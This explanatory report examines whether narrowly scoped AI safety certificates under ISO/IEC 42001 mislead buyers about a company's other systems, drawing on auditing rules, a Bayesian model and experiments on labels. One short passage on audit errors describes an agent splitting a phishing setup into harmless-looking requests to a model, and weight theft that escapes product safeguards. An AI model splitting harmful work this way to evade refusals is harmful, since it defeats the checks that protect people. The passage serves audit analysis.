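# Do narrowly scoped AI safety certificates mislead buyers about a company's overall safety?

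## What an AI safety certificate covers

An AI safety certificate is a document in which an outside body states that an AI system, or the way a company manages its AI systems, met a published set of requirements. Most companies that hold one sought it voluntarily, and they show it to customers who cannot inspect the systems themselves. Every certificate has a scope, which is the set of systems, activities, sites and organizational units it covers. The scope can be the whole company or a small part of it.

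A hypothetical company, Larkin, sells five AI systems: a customer-service chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants, a fraud detector for banks, a coding assistant and a program that reads photographs of skin lesions for clinics. Larkin hires an auditor to examine how it manages the chatbot. The auditor finds everything in order and issues a certificate for the chatbot alone. Larkin then states on its home page, "Our AI management is independently certified." A retail chain sees this and buys the applicant-ranking tool, wrongly believing that someone outside Larkin has examined it. The auditor did honest work, the certificate is accurate, and Larkin's statement is hard to call a lie. The question is whether buyers actually reason as this retailer did, and whether better-designed certificates, or better rules around them, would prevent the mistake.

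### Who does what

The best-known rules for AI are in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), known in the trade as ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are Geneva bodies that bring experts together to agree on standards. ISO neither inspects companies nor awards certificates, as Anda Bologa points out in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). A company can also follow the standard without an auditor. According to Standards Australia's guide *Spotlight on*, certification arrangements are not part of the text of ISO/IEC 42001.

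A certification body, usually a private firm, carries out the audit under a contract with the applicant, charges it a fee and issues the certificate if the audit goes well. An accreditation body examines the certification body and formally recognizes it as competent. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service gave the British Standards Institution the first such recognition under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. For this examination, India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a long checklist of clauses, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), and the certification body must list beside each clause which of its own procedures satisfies it.

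The company that receives the certificate is the holder. The buyer, who may be a professional purchaser or a consumer, has no contract with any of these parties, and the audit report goes only to the holder. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditors of management systems, a buyer can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, and the body must normally answer. The retailer in the example could have checked the certificate with one email if it had thought to ask.

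### Product certificates, management-system certificates and CE marking

A product certificate means that one product or system met stated requirements. If Larkin had sought one for the chatbot, testers would have asked the chatbot questions and scored its answers. They would have had no reason to look at the other four systems, or at how Larkin decides what to release. Language models are also harder to certify than products such as kettles, because developers keep changing them and the standards are less settled. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, reports that no widely adopted standards fully address whether a model performs consistently after retraining. It describes measures for language systems, such as detecting invented answers, as still in draft.

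A management-system certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, means that an organization runs a defined set of policies and processes. The auditor checks whether Larkin has assigned responsibility for the chatbot, assessed its risks, kept records and corrected what went wrong. Larkin itself measures how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer, using methods it chooses. A product-certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence to avoid repeating tests, but it also has to examine the product.

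A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it conforms to European Union law. Under the EU's AI Act, the mark will also go on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and systems that are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The assessment covers the individual system's risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as the provider's quality management. Under Article 43(2), providers of most Annex III systems carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body. Larkin would assess its own applicant-ranking tool, sign a declaration and affix the mark. For its skin-lesion reader, it would follow the procedure in medical-device law, which normally requires an outside body for such software. Its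 chatbot and coding assistant would not carry the mark, because ordinary uses of them are not high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union moved the start of the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the products in Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. They also clarified a grace period. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model without further obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. Larkin could launch its applicant-ranking tool in early 2027 and still be selling it, unchanged, in 2030 with no CE marking under the AI Act. Today, a CE marking on a medical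 device that contains AI indicates compliance with medical-device law, not with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not legally establish that a company complies with the AI Act, though buyers may also take it as evidence of compliance. The European Commission explains that under the Act, providers that follow harmonised standards benefit from a presumption of conformity. The Commission asked the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. They published the first one, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, in July 2026. According to CEPA, it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but the two are not interchangeable, and following the new standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission formally recognizes it.

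### From scope to renewal under ISO/IEC 42001

An organization seeking certification first chooses the scope. Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to determine and document the boundaries of its AI management system, taking into account its circumstances, its role (for example, developer, provider or user of AI) and the requirements of interested parties. The clause sets no minimum number of AI systems or share of the business that the scope must include.

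The choice of scope also affects what the standard's terms mean. The Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without deviations. It defines "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that is inside the scope, and "top management" as the people who direct and control that part. If Larkin limits the scope to its chatbot team, then under the standard that team is the organization, and the head of the team can be its top management.

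The scope statement on a certificate sets out what the certificate covers. Advice to applicants treats narrow scopes as normal. AIQI Consortium confirms that a company can certify a single department. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis*, from the British certification body ISOQAR, includes a model scope statement for a hosted platform "used exclusively by the tactical level operation managers" of the sales and marketing teams. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, from the audit firm Sensiba, tells companies to determine their AI roles first, then choose which systems to include, and then decide which teams and locations to cover. One of its sample statements covers a single AI agent sold by a fictional corporation. A certificate that covers only some of the holder's AI systems or activities is called a partial-scope certificate, and the standard treats it the same as any other.

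Next the organization assesses its risks, using its own criteria for which are acceptable. It considers the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and decides how to respond. It must also assess how each system could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. It then compares its controls, the measures it takes against risks, with the 38 listed in Annex A, which include an AI policy, a way for staff to report concerns, a deployment plan and event logs kept while a system is in use.

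The outcome is the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the holder applies and those it leaves out, with reasons. A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls and may add its own. If Larkin licenses the chatbot's underlying model from another firm, it might leave out some controls on training data and cite the licence as the reason. Two holders with certificates that look identical can therefore have been audited on quite different controls. A buyer needs the statement to see the difference, but the standard requires the holder to make the necessary controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

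Larkin must also audit itself and have its management review the results. The external audit has two stages, which NABCB sets out from the international rules. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, learn how the company has designed its system and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2 they check whether people follow the documents by interviewing staff, watching processes and going through records. They always work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer explaining this. According to a note to the same rules, a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

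People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major failure to meet the requirements, and if the certification body cannot verify the correction within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For minor failures, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct them, so it can be certified while it still has known faults.

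A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once each calendar year before renewal, and the first visit takes place within twelve months of the certification decision. These surveillance visits need not cover the full system, but they always cover complaints, changes and the holder's use of the certificate in its publicity. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole system again. Some certification bodies had been issuing one-year certificates within the three-year cycle to make sure clients paid for the next visit. In March 2026, European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, ruled that the certificate must show the three-year cycle.

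When a certificate holder persistently or seriously fails the requirements for one part of its scope, the certification body must remove that part, but the rest can stay certified. Suppose Larkin had first certified both the chatbot and the fraud detector, then seriously failed the requirements for managing the fraud detector. Larkin would then have a certificate for the chatbot alone, much like the one in the example. The new certificate would show the date of the change but would not have to give the reason for it.

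### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for auditors

Certification bodies had no published international rules specific to auditing AI management for the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, introduced them in July 2025. It supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

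Much of the standard concerns who may audit. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of audit training and recent audit experience. The team must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that should have prevented it. Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits can count instead. This exception is understandable in a new field, but it means some people leading audits in 2026 will know far more about information security than about AI.

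To protect its independence, the certification body also must not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, perform their internal audits, or outsource the certification audit. It must carry insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover. ISO/IEC 42006 states that this cover is for breaches of organizational obligations and "is not product liability".

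The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the holder has dealt with connections to services outside that scope, such as shared databases. Larkin could not have the chatbot certified while leaving out the team that handles safety complaints about it. It could still leave out the applicant-ranking tool, because that is a separate system and holders can choose which systems to certify.

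Before the audit, the applicant must declare what it will not show, which may include source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit properly without that material, and must refuse to go ahead if it cannot. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and make clear that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services.

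### What a buyer can infer about the company

A certificate for the chatbot can still be useful to someone buying the applicant-ranking tool. Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001, on leadership, requires top management to set an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and build the requirements into the ordinary running of the business. Top managers rarely deal with only one product. If Larkin's chief executive signed the policy, and the same safety staff and channel for reporting concerns serve all five systems, then an audit of the chatbot also provides some evidence about the conditions in which Larkin builds the other four. The clause on corrective action is also relevant to those systems, because it requires a holder that finds a fault to check whether similar ones exist.

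What the retailer can infer about the rest of the company depends on who counted as top management. If it was the chief executive, the retailer has learned a little about the company. If it was the head of a twelve-person chatbot team, with a policy written for that team, the retailer has learned next to nothing about the people who made the applicant-ranking tool. Certificates are not required to include this information. Larkin also chose which of its five systems to submit, and had good reason not to choose the worst-run one.

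Even for the chatbot, the certificate is not a finding that the model is safe. Under Annex A, the company defines how it will test a system and sets the criteria for the tests, and there is no common threshold for accuracy or harmful output. Designated managers approve whatever risk remains after the controls are in place. As the text is written, a company could therefore identify a hazard, record it, have those managers accept it, and still conform. AIQI Consortium suggests that a newly formed company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational, provided that its policies and procedures are in place and it can show evidence of them. If so, a company could be certified before any customer had used its product.

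The audit checks more than whether documents exist. Under ISO/IEC 42006, its objectives include determining whether the management system is effective and whether the company has identified the controls it needs for its risks. An auditor who found no serious testing of a risky system would have grounds to object. The certificate therefore gives the buyer moderate evidence that a group of people within its scope look for problems in an organized way. Judging how well their model behaves requires separate tests of the model.

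### What "mislead" means

People who say that a certificate misleads may mean any of three failures, and each requires its own comparison and evidence.

The certificate would be wrong about the chatbot itself if Larkin had shown the auditors invented test records, or if the auditors had missed that nobody read the complaints. Repeat audits, incident records and the accreditation body's own checks can reveal such problems.

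A holder's claim may not match its certificate, which readers can check by comparing the two texts. Larkin's sentence "Our AI management is independently certified" is literally true, but "our AI" includes five systems and the scope statement covers only one of them. Holders agree by contract not to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, and Larkin's sentence comes close to breaking that rule, if it does not break it.

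The buyer's belief may not match either the certificate or the claim. Finding out requires asking buyers what they concluded or watching what they do, because the documents don't record it. The retailer is wrong to think that an auditor examined the applicant-ranking tool, however good the tool is. If it also thinks that Larkin manages the tool well, it might be right by luck, but checking that would require evidence about the uncertified systems.

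Each of these failures can happen without any intention to deceive, and the third can happen without the first two. Larkin could rewrite its home page to read "ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for our customer-service chatbot", which would exactly match an accurate certificate, and a hurried purchaser might still think that Larkin's AI in general has passed inspection.

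## Why one certificate can change beliefs about a whole company

The hurried buyer who takes Larkin's chatbot certificate as a good sign about Larkin may be reasoning sensibly. Some companies work more carefully than others, outsiders can see little of how carefully a company works, and good work on one system is often evidence of good work on others. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how the auditor came to examine that system rather than another.

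### What certificates do for buyers

The usual case for certification is that sellers know far more about their products than buyers do. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) describe two kinds of product attribute that buyers struggle to assess. "Credence attributes" show up only as trends over many observations. For example, bias in a hiring tool might be detectable from the records of ten thousand applicants, but not from a single rejection. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release, cannot be seen from outside however long one watches. An auditor with access to the company can report on both.

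Without such reports, companies may not be able to profit from being safer. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to this problem. Buyers who cannot tell reliable goods from unreliable ones discount every seller's claims equally, so a company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot charge more than a rival that only makes the same claims. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and investors are not customers, though they do appraise companies professionally.

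Certificates can also be accurate. Cihon and colleagues review studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The studies found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices the standard requires, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. Cihon and colleagues also name two ways a certification scheme can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is wrong about what it certifies. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets the criteria, but the criteria do not achieve their purpose. The retailer's mistake about Larkin's applicant-ranking tool fits neither description, because the certificate never covered that tool.

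### When one product is evidence about its maker

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is easier or cheaper for those who have that quality. Passing an audit can signal that a company is careful, because a careful company already has most of the records and tests the auditor will ask for, while a careless one has to produce them from scratch.

A buyer can learn about the ranking tool from a signal about the chatbot only if something connects the two, such as shared managers, staff and policies, or a shared underlying model.

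A shared reputation can also connect a company's products. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, models a company that sells a new product under the name of an established one. Customers can judge the new product only by using it. If it turns out to be bad, they may conclude that the old product is bad too, and the company loses sales of both. The shared name therefore signals that the new product is good, and the old product's reputation serves as a bond that the company forfeits if the signal is false. The signal is credible if the bond is large enough. A company that launches the new product under a separate name risks less, so customers have less reason to trust the product.

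Economists disagree about how often a shared brand name signals quality in practice. Sridhar Moorthy argued in 2012 that it can do so only under narrow conditions, in part because sharing a name is usually cheaper than building a new one. Replying in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, Wernerfelt (2012) conceded that his original model had assumed the opposite and that he had never liked the assumption. He pointed to indirect costs, such as the risk to the old product, and to marketing managers who describe their intentions as signalling, but he accepted that the case needed more work. *On the Signaling and Feedback Effects of Umbrella Branding* (Thal, 2007) shows that a shared brand can signal that products are related in quality even when they have no technology in common. However, in Hakenes and Peitz's model in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, a company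 with an umbrella brand sometimes still chooses to make low-quality products.

A company has less to lose with a partial-scope certificate than with its brand name. If Larkin's ranking tool turns out to discriminate against older applicants, Larkin's reputation suffers, but its chatbot certificate stays valid because it doesn't cover the ranking tool. Larkin can therefore use the certificate to help sell all five systems, even though it could lose the certificate only over problems with the chatbot. The certificate is then evidence about the other four systems only because they share people and practices with the chatbot, and the strength of that evidence depends on how Larkin chose which system to submit.

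### How scope selection weakens the signal

Suppose that half of all AI companies are careful and half are careless, and that each has ten systems. A system is "sound" if it, or the way the company manages it, meets the standard. Each system is sound with probability 0.9 in a careful company and 0.3 in a careless one. The audit is always accurate, so only sound systems pass. Before any audit, a buyer should put the probability that a given system is sound at 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3.

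Let the certification body draw one of the ten systems at random, and let it pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the company is careful is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Each of the nine systems that nobody audited is sound with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

(The two results are the same only by coincidence.) A buyer of one of the other nine has good reason to be encouraged, because the probability that it is sound has risen from 0.60 to 0.75.

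Now let the company choose. It knows which of its systems are sound and submits one of those. The certificate then proves only that the company has at least one sound system, and almost every company does. The chance that all ten are unsound is one in ten billion for a careful company. For a careless company it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028, so 97.2% of careless companies can also get a certificate. The probability that a holder is careful is

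1 / (1 + 0.972) ≈ 0.51.

For the other nine systems it is easiest to count. A careful company has nine sound systems on average. One of them is the certified one, which leaves eight among the remaining nine, a share of 0.889. A careless company that has at least one sound system has 3.09 on average, which leaves 2.09 among nine, a share of 0.232. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two kinds of company (0.507 and 0.493, before rounding) gives

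0.507 × 0.889 + 0.493 × 0.232 ≈ 0.565.

This is lower than the buyer's initial 0.60. The company picked one sound system from its ten to certify, so the remaining nine are slightly worse on average, and the buyer has learned too little about the company to offset that. A buyer who treats the certified system as a random draw will estimate 0.75, when the correct figure is 0.565.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

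The result depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them raises some of the numbers and lowers others. In the table below, each row after the first two changes one thing about the case in which a company with ten systems submits one it knows to be sound.

| Situation | Probability that the company is careful | Probability that another of its systems is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.500 | 0.600 |
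| A randomly drawn system passes | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| The company submits one sound system out of ten | 0.507 | 0.565 |
| It has only two systems | 0.660 | 0.600 |
| It has fifty systems | 0.500 | 0.592 |
| Half of all companies do not know which systems are sound and pick blindly | 0.599 | 0.635 |
| Half of the careless companies do not bother to apply | 0.673 | 0.674 |
| The rules require five sound systems | 0.869 | 0.706 |

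The most important factor is how well a company knows which of its systems are sound. If no company could tell, the choice of which system to certify would be effectively random, and the buyer could go back to 0.75. Real companies probably have partial knowledge. They know which team keeps its records in order, but they can be wrong about what an auditor will find. Finding out whether they do submit their best-run parts would take field studies.

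The calculation also assumes that careful and careless companies are equally likely to apply. If certification is expensive and careless companies have more to fix first, fewer of them will apply, and the certificate will regain some of its value as a signal. But careless companies may want the certificate more, because they have less other evidence of safety to show buyers.

Within each kind of company, the model treats the ten systems as independent, but they might all run on the same base model and monitoring software. In the extreme case, either all ten are sound or all ten are unsound. The company then gains nothing by choosing which system to certify, and one pass proves the other nine sound as well. Shared components therefore make a partial-scope certificate more informative, if the auditor examined those components.

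A more demanding standard also makes a certificate more informative. In the example, the certificate is weak evidence that a company is careful because a careless company with ten systems to choose from nearly always has one that passes. If only 3% of a careless company's systems met the standard, about 26% of careless companies would have anything to submit, and a certificate would raise the probability that its holder is careful to 0.79. A lax auditor makes a certificate less informative. If one unsound system in five passed the audit, a pass by a randomly chosen system would put the probability that the company is careful at 0.68 and the probability that another of its systems is sound at 0.71, instead of 0.75 for both.

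Finally, the example has only passes and failures. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that when results are measured on a scale, evidence that someone has selected can be more informative than randomly chosen evidence. This holds for some patterns of random error, including the bell curve, but only if the reader expects the selection. If companies published the audit score of their best system, buyers could compare those scores, which they can't do with certificates that record only a pass.

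### Four forms of abstraction error

In scope selection, a company chooses what to have certified with its own interests in mind. People can make much the same mistake when nobody has tried to steer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error when someone examines one part correctly and then treats the finding as enough to judge the whole. The paper describes four forms of this error in audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

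Portfolio blindness means looking at the most visible or best-behaved system and missing the others. An AI developer has many more systems than it advertises, including research models, preview versions for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools. An auditor might find that the public chatbot is well controlled while nobody has reviewed an internal coding agent that has permission to change live servers.

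Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the audit, or when the version in use always differed slightly from the audited one. Even if the model stays the same, the system's behavior depends on its instructions, its filters, the tools it can use and how the company routes requests among models. Suppose an auditor examines Larkin's chatbot when it can only answer questions from a set of help pages. Two months later, Larkin allows it to search the web and issue refunds. The certificate hasn't expired, but the auditor never examined a chatbot with those abilities, so even a buyer of the certified system can be misled.

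A system built from safe components can still be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent, a program that lets the model use tools over many steps. An agent might prompt the model to find a company's staff list, then write a friendly email, then build a login page, and each request could look harmless even if together they set up a phishing attack. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls, so a bad result for one component does not show that the whole product is unsafe.

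A company has mismatched security boundaries when it protects what customers can see better than what they cannot. It may guard its public interface with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on poorly protected storage. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

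Only portfolio blindness resembles the worked example, where the danger lies in the other nine systems. The other forms of error would still occur even if a certification body chose systems at random. Brundage and colleagues say that such errors are not rare and conclude that auditors should mainly analyze the company as a whole. They also propose graded AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much an audit has ruled out. They support their argument with reasoning and examples, not a count of cases. The argument is strongest for large developers with many unreleased models. A firm that sells one product, built on a licensed model, has much less outside the scope of its certificate.

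### Should silence about the other systems warn the buyer?

A sceptic might answer that this need not mislead anyone, because Larkin has certified only one system out of five and a sensible buyer will wonder about the other four. This reply rests on an argument economists call unravelling, which goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and to Paul Milgrom, who reached it independently in the same year.

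Suppose sellers have products with a quality from 1 to 5, and each seller can prove its quality at no cost but can't lie about it. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3, so a seller with a 5 would gain by proving it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 would want to prove it too, and so on down. In the end, only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and buyers rightly take silence to mean the lowest quality.

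If the argument applied to the ten systems, a company would certify every sound one, because buyers would mark down any system without a certificate. A company with one certificate would then have exactly one sound system, and the probability that any of the other nine was sound would be zero. The figure of 0.565 depends on companies submitting just one system even when more would pass.

This reasoning needs conditions that AI certification does not currently meet. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) notes in its review of the theory that full disclosure can fail even among perfectly rational people if disclosure is costly, or if buyers are unsure what the seller has to disclose. Audits take money and staff time, so Larkin may have a sound fraud detector that it has not certified because the banks have never asked. The buyer also may not know how many systems Larkin has, or whether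 any of the others have failed an audit. Disclosure can also be risky because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a company that documents its systems' weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them.

A missing certificate is therefore only weak evidence against a system while certificates are uncommon. It would be stronger evidence if most sellers of applicant-ranking tools had them certified, because a buyer could then ask why Larkin had not done the same.

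Even where the conditions hold, people do not always draw the full conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a version of this game in a laboratory. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

Farina and Leccese ran an experiment closer to the situation of someone looking at a partial-scope certificate. They recruited 120 students at the University of Maryland and compared a game with one secret number to a game with two. In the second game, each sender saw two numbers between 1 and 5 and could show both, one or neither, but could not lie. Receivers guessed both numbers and earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. In 37% of rounds the sender showed only one number, and in 87% of those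 rounds the hidden number was no higher than the one shown. The hidden numbers averaged 1.83, but receivers guessed between about 2.5 and 2.7.

With no information, the best estimate of a number between 1 and 5 is 3. The receivers' guesses had therefore moved about a third of the way from 3 to the truth. Seeing one number did not make receivers more suspicious of the hidden one, since their guesses were about the same when the sender showed nothing. Senders expected lower guesses. When the experimenters asked for their beliefs in the later rounds, senders predicted an average guess of 1.75 for a number hidden beside a visible one. If companies also overestimate how suspicious their customers are, some will disclose more than their commercial interest requires.

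### Do people allow for selection when they know about it?

Buyers have to judge what a company's silence implies about its uncertified systems and, separately, how much the certified system proves about the company. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) examines the second question. It mentions a case much like scope selection, in which a third party can verify only some of a sender's evidence and the sender chooses which pieces to submit. It also cites research showing that mutual fund companies selectively promote their better-performing funds.

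The experiment involved 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each ball in the urns carried a letter from A to D. As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow. The sender saw the color of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it. In some sessions the sender could show the receiver one of these balls, and in others up to three. The receiver then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this guess was, whatever the true color. Everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

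When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a randomly drawn A. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, receivers put it at 0.64, so they clearly understood that selection mattered. But fifty draws from a yellow urn produce at least one A more than 99% of the time. If every sender had shown its best ball, an A would have been almost uninformative and the right answer would have been 0.50.

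Not every sender showed its best ball, which complicates the comparison. Some seemed reluctant to deceive and held back their good balls when the urn was yellow. In the sessions where senders could show up to three balls out of fifty, 17% of them belonged to this group. An A was therefore somewhat stronger evidence in practice than in theory. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers who saw one ball chosen from fifty still guessed about 10 percentage points too high on average. The researchers can explain the overall pattern by assuming that some receivers reason correctly and the rest take what they see at face value.

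The same experiment gives some support to the last row of the table, where a company must submit five systems. When senders had ten balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between receivers' guesses and the true color from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty balls, the correlation did not improve, presumably because three good balls are easy to find among fifty. By this reasoning, requiring a certificate to cover three systems would help buyers a good deal in judging Larkin, but little in judging a company with two hundred systems.

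Buyers of AI might do better or worse than these students. The students knew how many balls there were, played thirty rounds, and after each round saw everything the sender had been holding. A retailer usually has none of these advantages. It may buy one ranking tool in five years and never learn that the tool was unfair. But unlike the receivers in the experiment, a professional purchaser can write to Larkin and ask which systems the auditor examined, who chose them and why the ranking tool was not among them.

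Theory can show what a buyer should conclude from a certificate if they know how the company chose its scope. In laboratory games, people tend not to reason all the way to the right conclusion, even when they have that knowledge. Neither theory nor these games can show what share of real buyers see a certificate for one system and come to believe something false about another. Some buyers will read the scope statement and avoid the mistake. Others won't reason about the scope at all and will just come away with a good impression of the company, which psychologists call a halo effect.

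## Experiments on what people infer from labels

A halo effect is easiest to see when a label has no bearing on the quality that people infer from it. Larkin's case is harder to judge because the chatbot's certificate may be some evidence about the safety of the applicant-ranking tool. This section starts with experiments on labels that carry no information about the inferred quality, then covers labels on one product of a brand, and then opinions of the company itself.

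### Labels read as evidence of unrelated qualities

Organic rules govern how farmers and manufacturers produce food, not how many calories it contains. In *The “organic” path to obesity?*, Schuldt and Schwarz (2010) showed 114 psychology students the nutrition label of either ordinary Oreo cookies or Oreos "made with organic flour and sugar". Both labels listed 160 calories for two cookies, and the instructions drew attention to the figure. The students then rated how the calories compared with those in other brands, from 1 (fewer) to 7 (more). The ordinary cookies averaged 5.17 and the organic ones 3.94, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. According to the University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss*, 38% thought the organic cookies had fewer calories than competing brands, compared with 12% for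 the ordinary ones. The students also thought it acceptable to eat the organic cookies more often.

Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the average student did not believe that organic Oreos were low in calories. The organic claim only led students to rate a cookie they considered fattening as about equal to other brands. A student could also have accepted the figure of 160 and assumed that other brands had more. But organic flour gives no reason to change a guess about other brands, and students changed theirs even with the correct number on the page.

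In a second experiment, 214 students read about Susie, who wants to lose weight and is thinking of skipping her evening run. They were more lenient if she had just chosen an organic dessert (5.42 out of 7) than a conventional one (4.99). This effect was much smaller, at 0.27 standard deviations, and only just reached statistical significance. The students were about as lenient when she had eaten no dessert (5.37) as when she had chosen the organic one.

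Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz (2012), in *The “Fair Trade” Effect*, found the same kind of inference with chocolate. Participants who read that a fictional company paid cocoa farmers 50% more than the market price judged its chocolate lower in calories than other participants did, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie*. A second experiment used no label, only a description of how a company treated its workers. A subgroup of participants thought the chocolate had fewer calories when the company provided excellent wages and health care than when it paid poorly and provided no health care. These participants reasoned from a company to its product, whereas Larkin's buyer reasons from one product to the company. Still, they treated good conduct as a trait that extends across the whole business, including the recipe.

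*Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* describes an experimental market in which sellers could signal their spending on social responsibility with third-party certification or with unsubstantiated claims. Certification increased this spending and distinguished the sellers who spent more from those who spent less. Unsubstantiated claims did neither, but they could lead buyers to pay more for the same level of responsibility. Larkin's home-page claim is certified for the chatbot but unsubstantiated for the other four systems.

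### When one product of a brand has a label

Food companies often certify a few products and sell them beside uncertified ones under the same brand. Wulf (2018), in *Three Essays on Spillover Effects of Product Certifications on Non-Certified Bystander Products*, studied how this affects the uncertified products. In her first two experiments, it hurt them, whereas they would have benefited if buyers had simply extended a good impression across the brand.

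At a university summer event, Wulf offered 102 visitors a choice of four kinds of peanuts, two flavors from each of two brands. For half of the visitors, one flavor of the first brand had an organic label. With the label, that flavor's share of choices rose from 11.5% to 36.0%, while the share of the same brand's other flavor fell from 48.1% to 28.0%. The rival brand's shares changed little. The labeled flavor's gain had to come from the other three kinds, but most of it came from the same brand.

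In the second experiment, which also measured opinions, Wulf asked 283 students to choose among three coffees, two from one brand and one from a competitor. When one of the first brand's coffees had a fair-trade label, the share of students choosing its other, uncertified coffee fell from 32.9% to 11.9%. Ratings of how fairly the company produced that uncertified coffee fell from 3.45 to 2.94 on a seven-point scale. The competitor's coffee was rated about 2.9 with or without the label beside it, so the uncertified coffee lost its small advantage. The difference between the label's effects on the two brands' coffees was only marginally significant, so the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

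Wulf drew on interviews with 14 consumers to explain the result. One reasoned, much like Larkin's retailer, that certifying one product "indicates the quality of the whole brand". Others became suspicious. One wondered why a company would pay fair wages for one coffee but not another, and a second had never thought about a product's missing label until a certified one appeared beside it.

Wulf then tried to measure these reactions separately in an experiment with 85 students and an organic label on one of a brand's two yoghurts. She estimated that direct comparison with the certified yoghurt lowered the perceived quality of the other yoghurt by 0.45 points out of seven, that a better opinion of the certified yoghurt raised it by 0.35, and that confusion about what the brand stood for lowered it by 0.20. The total loss was about 0.3 points. The three separate estimates are less certain than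 the total because Wulf randomized only the label. People who like one of a brand's yoghurts tend to like the other anyway, and this can look like an effect of the certificate.

### Who chose the certified product

Wulf's interviewees also distinguished between labels that a company applies for and test results from a consumer organization, which picks the products itself. She compared the two in an experiment with 128 students. When one yoghurt had an organic label, the three estimated effects on the brand's other yoghurt again added up to a loss of about 0.3 points, compared with a gain of about 0.3 points when the label was from a consumer test.

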